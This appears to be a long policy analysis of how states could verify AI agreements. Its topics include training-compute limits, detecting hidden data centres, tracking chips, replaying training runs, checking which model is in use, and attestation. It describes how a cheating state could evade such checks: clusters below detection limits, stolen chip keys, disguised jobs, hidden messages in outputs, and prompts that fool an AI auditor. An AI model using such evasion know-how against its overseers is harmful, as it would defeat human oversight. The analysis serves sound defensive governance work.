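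How much distillation helped Chinese developers is less certain. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) cites an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that distilled models' capabilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

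Distillation weakens a frontier-only rule because it lets a state gain from a rival's large training run without a large run of its own. Inspectors could account for every chip in that state and find no violation. But if an agreement stopped the leaders from training stronger models, followers that depend on distillation would have nothing new to copy and would probably slow down as well. The catch-up rate in the table above would then fall, though nobody knows by how much.

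### Once a dangerous model exists

A frontier-only rule faces its most serious problem after a single failure. Barnett argues that if anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling large training runs is no longer enough, even if the developer never releases the model.

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on just a few. If its developer promised to delete it, rivals would find that hard to verify. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also creates many copies, because developers spread the weights across large numbers of chips and save the model at intervals. Tamper-proof logs of the training would help, but someone could still extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer would be in the best position to do so. Even a state that destroyed every copy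 could have no way to convince its rivals. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The rivals would therefore have to watch for anyone running the model. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as research on biological weapons, or confirm that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to cover every cluster that could run the model, even very small ones. If the developer published the weights or someone stole them, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using them. He concludes that governments should prevent such models from being trained.

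The argument about deletion is convincing, at least between states that don't trust each other, but it is harder to say when it begins to apply. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. His plan would let people keep running existing models because he considers them below that threshold, but he acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure it. Laboratories are trying hard to automate AI research, so one of them could build a model that crosses the threshold before any government noticed.

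The damage a hidden copy could do also depends on how many chips its owner has. A small team might need only a few chips to write malicious software or get help with a pathogen. A few chips would not be enough for the sort of work that OpenAI gave to 10,000 agents, and a state that wanted to transform its army or economy with a secret model would need large data centres to run it. AI research is the exception, because if half of past innovations needed so little compute, a hidden model on a small cluster might find methods that make the next dangerous model much cheaper to train.

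### What a frontier-only rule is good for

A frontier-only rule can still be useful because inspectors would have few developers to watch. That number may stay small because the largest training runs keep growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in these runs has grown about 5-fold a year, and the largest have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep buying huge numbers of chips. Watching a handful of companies also requires much less access than watching every developer, and in Coe and Vaynman's theory, the amount of access often determines whether states can agree.

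The rule would also give governments warning. Dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the leading models, and open-weight models follow some four to ten months later. A government that learns what the leading models can do can therefore anticipate what many people will soon be able to do. In those months, software companies could repair the flaws that a new model is good at finding, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen customers better, though there would not be enough time to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Without the rule, a government might learn of a dangerous capability only when anyone could download a model that has it.

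The best reason to accept a frontier-only rule is that the balance between rival states may depend mostly on the leading systems. Washington and Beijing each fear most that the other will pull too far ahead to catch. A model that matches last year's frontier doesn't cause that fear, however widely the model is available. For this purpose, algorithmic progress also threatens the rule less than the table suggests, because the leaders benefit from better methods too. If everyone's training becomes ten times more efficient, the developer with the most chips will usually still be ahead.

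The parties would do better to define the frontier by rank than by a fixed threshold. They could, for example, monitor each country's five largest training runs every year. That rule would keep up with the technology, whereas a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as training runs grow. A ranking rule would still miss a lead that came from a secret breakthrough in methods or from running a model on an enormous scale. To cover the second case, the parties would have to extend the rule to the largest uses of inference and to models that laboratories use internally but don't release. This would require more access, but only at the same few companies. Ansari thinks training thresholds can't work alone but are useful for picking out the models that deserve closer attention.

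The rule is much less suited to stopping the spread of cyber or biological capabilities. A rival's lead depends on how its models compare with others, but a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is just as dangerous after the frontier has moved on. Suppose that capability first appears in a closed model in January 2027. If the measured lags hold, an open-weight model will have it between May and November 2027, and a gaming chip will be able to run a model that has it between July 2027 and January 2028. From then on, monitoring the largest training runs does nothing to stop the capability from spreading. The rule also does little to control narrow military systems, such as drone targeting software, which may need very little compute to train.

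An agreement could delay the spread of such capabilities by forbidding laboratories to publish the weights of models that have them. The ban would have to cover models well behind the frontier and every country with a capable developer, because a single release would defeat it. It would therefore need the agreement of other countries, whereas the United States and China could settle a rule about each other's lead between themselves.

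## Whether undeclared data centres can be found

A rule that covers each country's five largest training runs works only if inspectors know about all five. Every other rule based on compute has the same weakness. If a government can keep a large group of chips off the register, inspectors see only the computing power it chose to show them.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: making sure that chips already monitored stay within the rules, following new chips from the factory into monitored buildings, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Covering smaller clusters makes the first two tasks more expensive but not fundamentally harder, because monitors deal with each chip individually. As a last resort, they can cut the power to a monitored building or stop chip production. Finding undeclared chips does become fundamentally harder, because a smaller data centre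 looks like more of the buildings around it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement to fail at this task first. Yet two of the four drafts with numerical limits, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include none of the detection measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

### Recognising a data centre from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database, a modern AI data centre differs from a warehouse or factory because it combines cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's researchers estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implied about 210 megawatts of cooling and almost exactly matched a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one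 type of cooling for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

Repeated satellite images also show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs, so a rival can learn of a large site well before it is complete. The images are also a useful check on what owners announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared them with official accounts of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both.

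A site that nobody has mentioned is harder to find. The public evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to look for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in his sample above 10 MW, which is roughly what 10,000 H100 chips need. It missed all four of the smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence for a detection limit, and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might have found a 7 MW site. The amount of work in a real search would also depend on false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one in every 100 of a country's 100,000 plausible buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

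Cooling equipment provides better support for a limit near 10,000 chips. At 10 MW, data centres use arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Just 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a big array beside a small building stands out. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble ordinary air conditioning.

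Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A 1 MW load could belong to a large hospital or a cold store, and a 0.1 MW load is one of millions of similar size.

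The number of candidate sites also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures include data centres with no AI chips, and the 10 MW figure is probably an undercount, partly because Chinese sites are missing. Inspectors could plausibly visit several hundred large sites, but not tens of thousands of small ones.

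Even above 10 MW, some sites are hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. More efficient chips also increase the computing power that fits under 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 10 MW supports nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents.

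All of this assumes that nobody is hiding data centres. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure is based on a single open study, that concealment needs more research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

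### What 10,000 chips could train

The detection limit matters because it determines how much computing a cluster could do without being found. The table assumes 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, as in the earlier calculation for 16 chips.

| H100-equivalents | Visible from above if nobody hides it? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
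| 1,000 | Doubtful | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The strictest limits on training are the easiest to break in secret. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month without any distinctive cooling. The same cluster would take ten months to reach the 10²⁵ limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a cluster at the edge of detection would take 29 days. Miotti's and Aguirre's bans on training above 10²⁷ would be much harder to break secretly, since even the cluster at the edge of detection would need about eight years. But both would also require a licence above 10²⁵, and a cheater could evade that requirement as easily as Al Ramiah's ban.

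The thresholds for registering or licensing hardware are even weaker. They start at 16, 100 and 1,000 H100s, and no one has shown how to find sites that small by satellite. They can bind owners who declare their chips, but finding those who don't would require other evidence.

Eight years is also a high estimate. Scher and colleagues assume a more efficient cheater, who could reach 10²⁷ FLOP with 10,000 H100s in a little over three years. A cheater could also wait for training to require less compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and a cluster that would need eight years to train it today could then do so in 29 days.

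### Counting chips by owner

Researchers can also trace the chips that manufacturers have sold to their buyers. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, can be traced to the company that owns them. But Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. A government with the same information would know, for instance, that Microsoft owned many chips, but not where most of them were.

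The 15 percent figure partly reflected how hard anyone had looked. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. These results are impressive for a small research group with no power to inspect sites, but they are much weaker evidence that small sites can be found. The 96 sites in the database in late November averaged 157 MW, more than 15 times the size at which detection starts to fail. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of AI compute.

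Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers, and the other 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a single group. Most of these chips are not deliberately hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, and it records who owns chips, not who uses them or which country they are in.

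Most of the sites in the database are American, and most of the chips with named owners belong to large American companies. Beijing can therefore learn far more from open sources about American computing power than Washington can about China's, which is a serious limitation for an agreement between them. Researchers can still study large Chinese sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and estimated its capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, which would be about 78,000 H100-equivalents.

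### Following new chips from the factory

Chips not yet made are easier to track, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list TSMC, which also dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre, where location checks could confirm that it stayed. The parties would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else and would shut any factory whose output they couldn't track.

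If chip tracking worked from the first day of an agreement, a secret stockpile could not grow, so the search for hidden chips would have to succeed only once. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, because they expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites, none of which would need to be large enough to attract attention.

More efficient training could weaken this approach, because older or simpler chips might then be good enough for a forbidden model, and a small secret factory could make those. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied. Consumer chips could also weaken the approach, since they are far more widely dispersed and the analysis leaves them out.

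China's own chip industry is a more immediate problem. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a joint American and Chinese regime proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It names the Chinese manufacturer SMIC alongside TSMC and Intel, and calls control over the chip supply "easy" because the United States, China and their close partners host all the relevant factories. That is true if both governments cooperate, but American inspectors would have to trust a Chinese factory's production figures or work inside it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

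### Money and insiders

Much of what outsiders know about chip ownership comes from company accounts. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates describes how researchers divide that half among the customers using analysts' figures, then compare the result with each company's capital spending. Keeping Meta's share at 11 percent implied that Nvidia chips were taking up less of Meta's growing budget in 2025. That seemed wrong, so the researchers raised the share to about 13 percent.

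This method is good enough to rank the biggest owners but far too coarse to detect cheating. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024. One percent of those sales is 27,000 chips, enough for nearly three clusters at the detection limit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from public filings that China has legally bought over 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. That range spans 175,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 17 clusters of 10,000, even though ChinaTalk has more confidence in this figure than in any of its others for China.

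Records of individual purchases could reveal more. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, 10,000 would cost about $310 million. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare these purchases with customs data. It cites a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's suspicious activity report helped expose an international bribery scheme. The method should work best on imported chips, because a Chinese company that buys Chinese chips through a Chinese bank creates no record that the US government can demand.

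Reports from workers may be the best way to find a small secret site, but a small site also has fewer workers who could report it. Suppose each worker has a 1 percent chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 63 percent with 100 workers and 10 percent with ten. A government would also choose workers it trusted, which would lower both figures.

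Researchers disagree about how much to expect from whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues include both among their six main layers of verification, with satellite images only as a supplement, but rate their effectiveness as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught. Wasil and colleagues cite the American financial regulator's reward programme as a precedent. It paid three whistleblowers $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Those whistleblowers reported a company to a regulator that invited such reports, whereas an engineer who reports a state project to a rival country's inspectors may face a treason charge, so an agreement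 would have to offer much stronger protection.

### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That remainder is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project is more optimistic, expecting the two governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips with the help of manufacturers' customer records. It also estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

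How much a secret 1.5 percent share of chips matters depends on the agreement's purpose. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That may be good enough for an agreement meant to keep either side from pulling far ahead. But 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, and if their owner could run them as one cluster, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest training limit in any of the four drafts, in about three months.

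## Checking declared training and models without exposing secrets

After a government declares its data centres, inspectors still have to find out what the chips inside are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out that even a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Inspectors also need to be able to use these tools to check compliance without showing a rival the weights, code and data that a laboratory most wants to protect.

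Most of the methods rely on cryptographic commitments. A laboratory runs a file through a function that turns it into a short string, called a hash, and gives the hash to inspectors. They can't reconstruct the file from the hash, but if the laboratory later produces a different file, its hash won't match. The laboratory can therefore commit to its weights and training data during a run, then reveal small parts of them months later in a secure place.

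### How much compute a run used

No chip can yet report how much computing it has done in a way that a rival could trust, so Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting". The chips' owner records what every chip did and when. Verifiers confirm some of the entries, for instance by rerunning parts of the listed jobs. The owner then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

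Lower limits on training compute require more complete accounts. A data centre with 20,000 H100s, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do about 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP in a year. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, verifiers have to account for 96 percent of the year's chip-hours. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they have to account for 99.6 percent, which leaves little room for failed jobs and sloppy records.

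An owner could also overstate how long a job took, claiming 100 hours when it took 80, and use the other 20 for something else. To catch this, verifiers would need to know how fast the job should run on particular chips and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list that kind of modelling among the field's unsolved problems.

Power meters offer a rough independent check on declared training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of the language model BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kWh a day during training. Meter readings reveal nothing about the model, but an inspector can't use them to tell training from a climate simulation that draws the same power. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

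### Whether the reported training produced the weights

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a training run after the fact. Each AI chip would occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the run, including the code, the data and regular copies of the weights. Inspectors would later read the logs from a sample of chips and ask the developer which recorded run produced each hashed set of weights. They would also repeat short stretches of the run to see whether the weights changed as recorded.

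*SciCheck* (2026) describes a version of the re-running step. The developer divides the run into short segments and records, for each one, the weights at the start and end, the state of the training program, and which batches of data it used. After each full pass through the data, the developer combines the hashes of these records into a single hash and posts it to a ledger. It then keeps only the segments picked for checking and deletes the rest, which saves a great deal of storage. A verifier loads the starting weights of a chosen segment, repeats the steps, and measures how far the result is from the recorded end weights, relative to how far the weights moved. The two match, apart from tiny numerical differences, unless the developer used different data from what it recorded, altered the updates or did no real computation for that segment.

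*OVIG* (2026) describes a similar system for customers who pay another company to train a model. A committee replays random intervals of the training, and the company gets paid only if every replayed interval falls within an agreed margin.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run is false. If 100 segments in a run of 10,000 are false, a verifier who repeats 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of the false ones. If only five are false, because the developer slipped in a small amount of forbidden data, the chance drops to 14 percent.

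Repeating 300 segments also means redoing 3 percent of the run. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, this would take 1,000 H100s almost three months. The verifiers would use three times as much compute as the largest training run that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would allow.

Somebody also has to do this work with the developer's real weights, code and data. Scher and Thiergart imagine a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) instead proposes that each side supply computers it trusts. Both sets of computers repeat the same job, and the parties compare the results under controlled conditions, so neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

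A match shows that these steps, applied to this data, lead to these weights. It doesn't show that the data is harmless or that the developer stopped training where the record ends. A government might also design code and data that pass a partial re-run while hiding something else, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as another unsolved problem. *SciCheck* and *OVIG* assume weaker opponents, such as scientists and cloud companies that might cut corners.

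Zero-knowledge proofs could spare the developer from opening its files. They let anyone check mathematically that a calculation was correct without learning the secret inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that an output came from a committed model, or that a training step followed from committed data and weights. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because developers can keep most of the model fixed.

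Recent analyses consider zero-knowledge verification impractical for the largest training runs. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, attribute this to current designs and propose another. In their design, the developer commits in advance to a private description of the run, equipment records traffic between the machines, and the proofs cover the exact arithmetic that the chips performed. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years to develop and would slow training by less than 10 percent. They also list thirteen open problems. The design covers only the pretraining of one common type of model, so a developer could still make large changes to the model afterwards.

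A proof that takes much less computation shows only that a finished model performs as well as its developer says on inputs that an auditor chose. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the length of the training run. Such a proof could help a buyer, but a rival could not use it to check whether the run was above a compute threshold.

### Whether chips are training a model or only running one

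An agreement that limits training but allows inference needs a way to distinguish the two. Ansari reports that researchers trained software on records from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster to recognise AI training, and that it was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs. The software used measurements of power draw, network traffic, and how busy the chips and their memory were, so an inspector using it would not see any code.

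The people who ran those jobs had no reason to disguise them, and nobody has systematically tested the method on disguised jobs. Even if no one disguised their jobs, 95 percent accuracy could produce many false alarms. If ten jobs in 1,000 were training runs, and the software was wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions, it would flag about 50 other jobs along with nine or ten training runs.

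Scher and Thiergart find a physical limit more promising. Inspectors would split the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Text takes up little space, so each group could still answer users' questions. But to train one model together, the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. If the outside connection carried 100,000 fragments of text a second, at four bytes each, it would take 58 days to send one update to a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight.

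This check suits rivals because inspectors need to see the cables but not the code. But developers can compress updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. They could also train on a single group of chips. At the rate assumed above, 128 H100s would take 23 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the most post-training that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would permit on an existing model. A bandwidth limit is therefore much better at preventing the training of a new frontier model than at preventing changes to an existing one.

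The owner could also hide forbidden work among permitted jobs. To detect this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a possible next step, in which the verifier receives only signed hashes and the owner keeps the original data. The verifier then picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to enter the matching data into a secure system, which reports the result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. If declared jobs explain all the traffic, no undeclared job could have sent out its results.

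Some of the traffic will always be hard to explain, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output. Whatever it fails to predict could be a hidden message, so better predictions reduce the amount of information that could be hidden in the output.

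Limiting how much information a data centre can hide in its output stops some kinds of cheating but not others. If a data centre sends out a billion fragments of text a day, each with a hundredth of a bit that verifiers can't explain, it would take about 2,200 years to smuggle out a terabyte of weights, but only 12 minutes to smuggle out a ten-kilobyte document. The method could keep a secretly trained model inside the building, but not a short description of a new training technique.

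### Whether the approved model is the one in use

A test result is of little use if the developer then runs a different model. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary customer access generally did not give outsiders enough information to confirm that the model a provider had evaluated was the one it served.

Verifiers could check this by replaying answers. The developer commits to the approved weights and records each request and answer. Verifiers choose some at random, run the approved model on the same requests in a secure place, and see whether it gives the same answers. With 3,000 random replays, they would have a 95 percent chance of exposing a substitute that had produced one answer in a thousand. An army that used a secret model for only a few important questions would probably escape detection.

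The same model can give slightly different numbers on different runs, which complicates the comparison. Chips round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. These small differences can change which word a model picks, and every later word may then change too.

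If verifiers tolerate small rounding differences, a cheat could blame any mismatch on rounding or use the tolerance to hide messages in ordinary answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports experiments with two widely used, unmodified inference programs and concludes that modern systems give identical results as long as the verifier knows certain key factors. This is encouraging because verifiers could then insist on an exact match. But the owner would have to record those factors for every answer, and the verifier would have to reproduce them. To check a Chinese data centre, American verifiers would probably need Huawei chips that they were willing to trust.

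### What chips can report about themselves

A chip with its own secret key can sign a statement about which program it has loaded, a process called attestation. Confidential computing combines attestation with encrypted memory, so outsiders can confirm which program is running but can't see the data. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), Microsoft offers an AI service built this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar ones.

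These services are meant to protect customers from the company that runs the model, but in arms control the suspected cheat is the state that controls the building and can take the chips apart. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand such an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable today, at a limited scale, for work that isn't very sensitive.

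Attestation can also support the location check that times a chip's reply to a server. A reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this check as highly effective, unintrusive and feasible within about a year, though the check provides little information about chips in transit or storage. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's secret key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and send the real chip somewhere else.

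In-person inspections can also be deceived. According to a 2026 indictment described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme used non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors, and one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector would have detected the replicas at once by having the servers sign a message or even run a program.

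Other designs would have chips count or limit their own work. Under offline licensing, each chip carries an allowance that shrinks with every calculation. When it runs out, the owner has to load a new licence with a valid digital signature, but never has to connect the chip to a network.

Ansari compares several ways to build such a counter. One spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the licence independently. Together they would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Another seals a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but the whole design depends on that one part. The cheapest option is to use the counters that H100s already have, but they exist for debugging, and the owner can reach them through the chip's software.

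| Check | State of development | Main weakness against a rival state | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | In use | Leave out privately owned chips | Ansari |
| Confidential computing | In use for less sensitive work | Owner can tamper with the chips | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Location from reply times | About a year away | Stolen keys can fake a location | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
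| Guarantee processor beside existing chips | Under two years to design and test, as of 2024 | Everything depends on one part | Scher and Thiergart |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a training run | About three years to a proof of concept | Thirteen open problems | Peigné and colleagues |
| Counters or licences built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread | No working prototype | Ansari |

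The estimates for equipment that doesn't exist yet deserve the least confidence. The two years that Scher and Thiergart estimated have now passed, and Ansari still placed the guarantee processor among the designs without a working prototype. More generally, he finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. He argues that engineers should aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because nobody can make hardware that a government can't open.

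Better engineering won't solve the political problem with licensing. Whoever issues the licences can switch off the other side's computers, and neither Washington nor Beijing would give a rival that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. But if both governments had to approve each licence, either could halt the other's AI industry by refusing to sign.

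### Six layers and two designs

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues would combine six of them. One uses security features in the AI chips. Two use equipment outside the chips: taps that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

Together, these six layers must confirm that the owner truthfully reported its training and outputs, that the models, code and data have the properties the rules require, that known data centres are doing no unreported work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues intend each layer to be capable of all this by itself once fully developed, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

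Combining layers helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each have a 60 percent chance of exposing a violation together have a 94 percent chance. But a government that tightly controls its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the six layers had a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the parties would face at least one in about a quarter of years.

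Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every engineering difficulty they identified. They still expect determined cheats to be able to get around the chip and equipment layers until research has advanced substantially. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, so an agreement signed soon would have to depend on those layers, even though their effectiveness is the hardest to estimate.

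Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres after a few years of serious effort, and that research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper and safer. The forecast for data centres rests on two designs. In both, equipment at the data centre produces commitments to all the code, data and weights that the chips use. One design produces these commitments with the confidential computing features of existing chips, and the other with new devices in the network. The owner later sends the originals, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the originals match the commitments, run the agreed tests, and release only the results.

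Harack and colleagues think the network devices could take as little as several months of focused work. The devices wouldn't need the most advanced factories, so the two sides could make them together. New features inside AI chips would take years, and nobody can inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A state could also run both designs side by side, so that a flaw in one wouldn't defeat the other.

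Their estimate covers designing, building and installing devices, and they admit that the cost and time of doing this at scale are largely unknown. Nobody has built a neutral data centre either. It would hold the most valuable secrets of both countries' laboratories, making it a major target for spies.

### How much a check still reveals

A low-leakage check must reveal only whether a party has complied, a property Daley calls filterability. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Several other designs from 2026 instead set a limit on leakage in advance.

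*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) places an AI auditor inside a secure part of a computer, where it reads a laboratory's code or data and answers questions about them. A cap on the number of questions limits what a hostile verifier can extract to about 80 bits per session. That is enough to reveal eight three-digit settings from a training recipe, at about ten bits each, and weekly sessions could reveal more than 4,000 bits a year. The limit is the same whether the facts revealed are trivial or valuable.

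A working prototype in *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* can restrict the auditor's answer to a single bit, such as yes or no. Both parties sign the exact plan the auditor will follow, and the auditor's model is open-weight so both can examine it. A party that believes the auditor has wrongly accused it can submit more evidence, which the auditor assesses inside the same secure system.

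Openness also helps a cheat, who can practise on an identical copy of the auditor until some wording fools it. The designers propose ways to detect such tricks, but acknowledge that an agreement between the United States and China would need much more careful thought about hardware and software weaknesses. One reader suggested using five models from five countries and releasing only what a majority agreed on.

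Even zero-knowledge systems reveal some information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes proofs that a commercial model produced a given answer, and lists what they would disclose, including how long the model reasoned, the timing of the reply, and when the provider updated the model. The system hides the total number of requests and how the provider groups them. Customers of a commercial service already see much of the disclosed information, so the proofs would reveal little more. For a secret government model, though, the update dates alone would show a rival how quickly the project was moving.

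Proofs that require less computation can reveal more about a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the verifier looks up randomly chosen weights and intermediate values. This takes less computation than proving the whole calculation but exposes small pieces of the model.

### Whether a model has a dangerous capability

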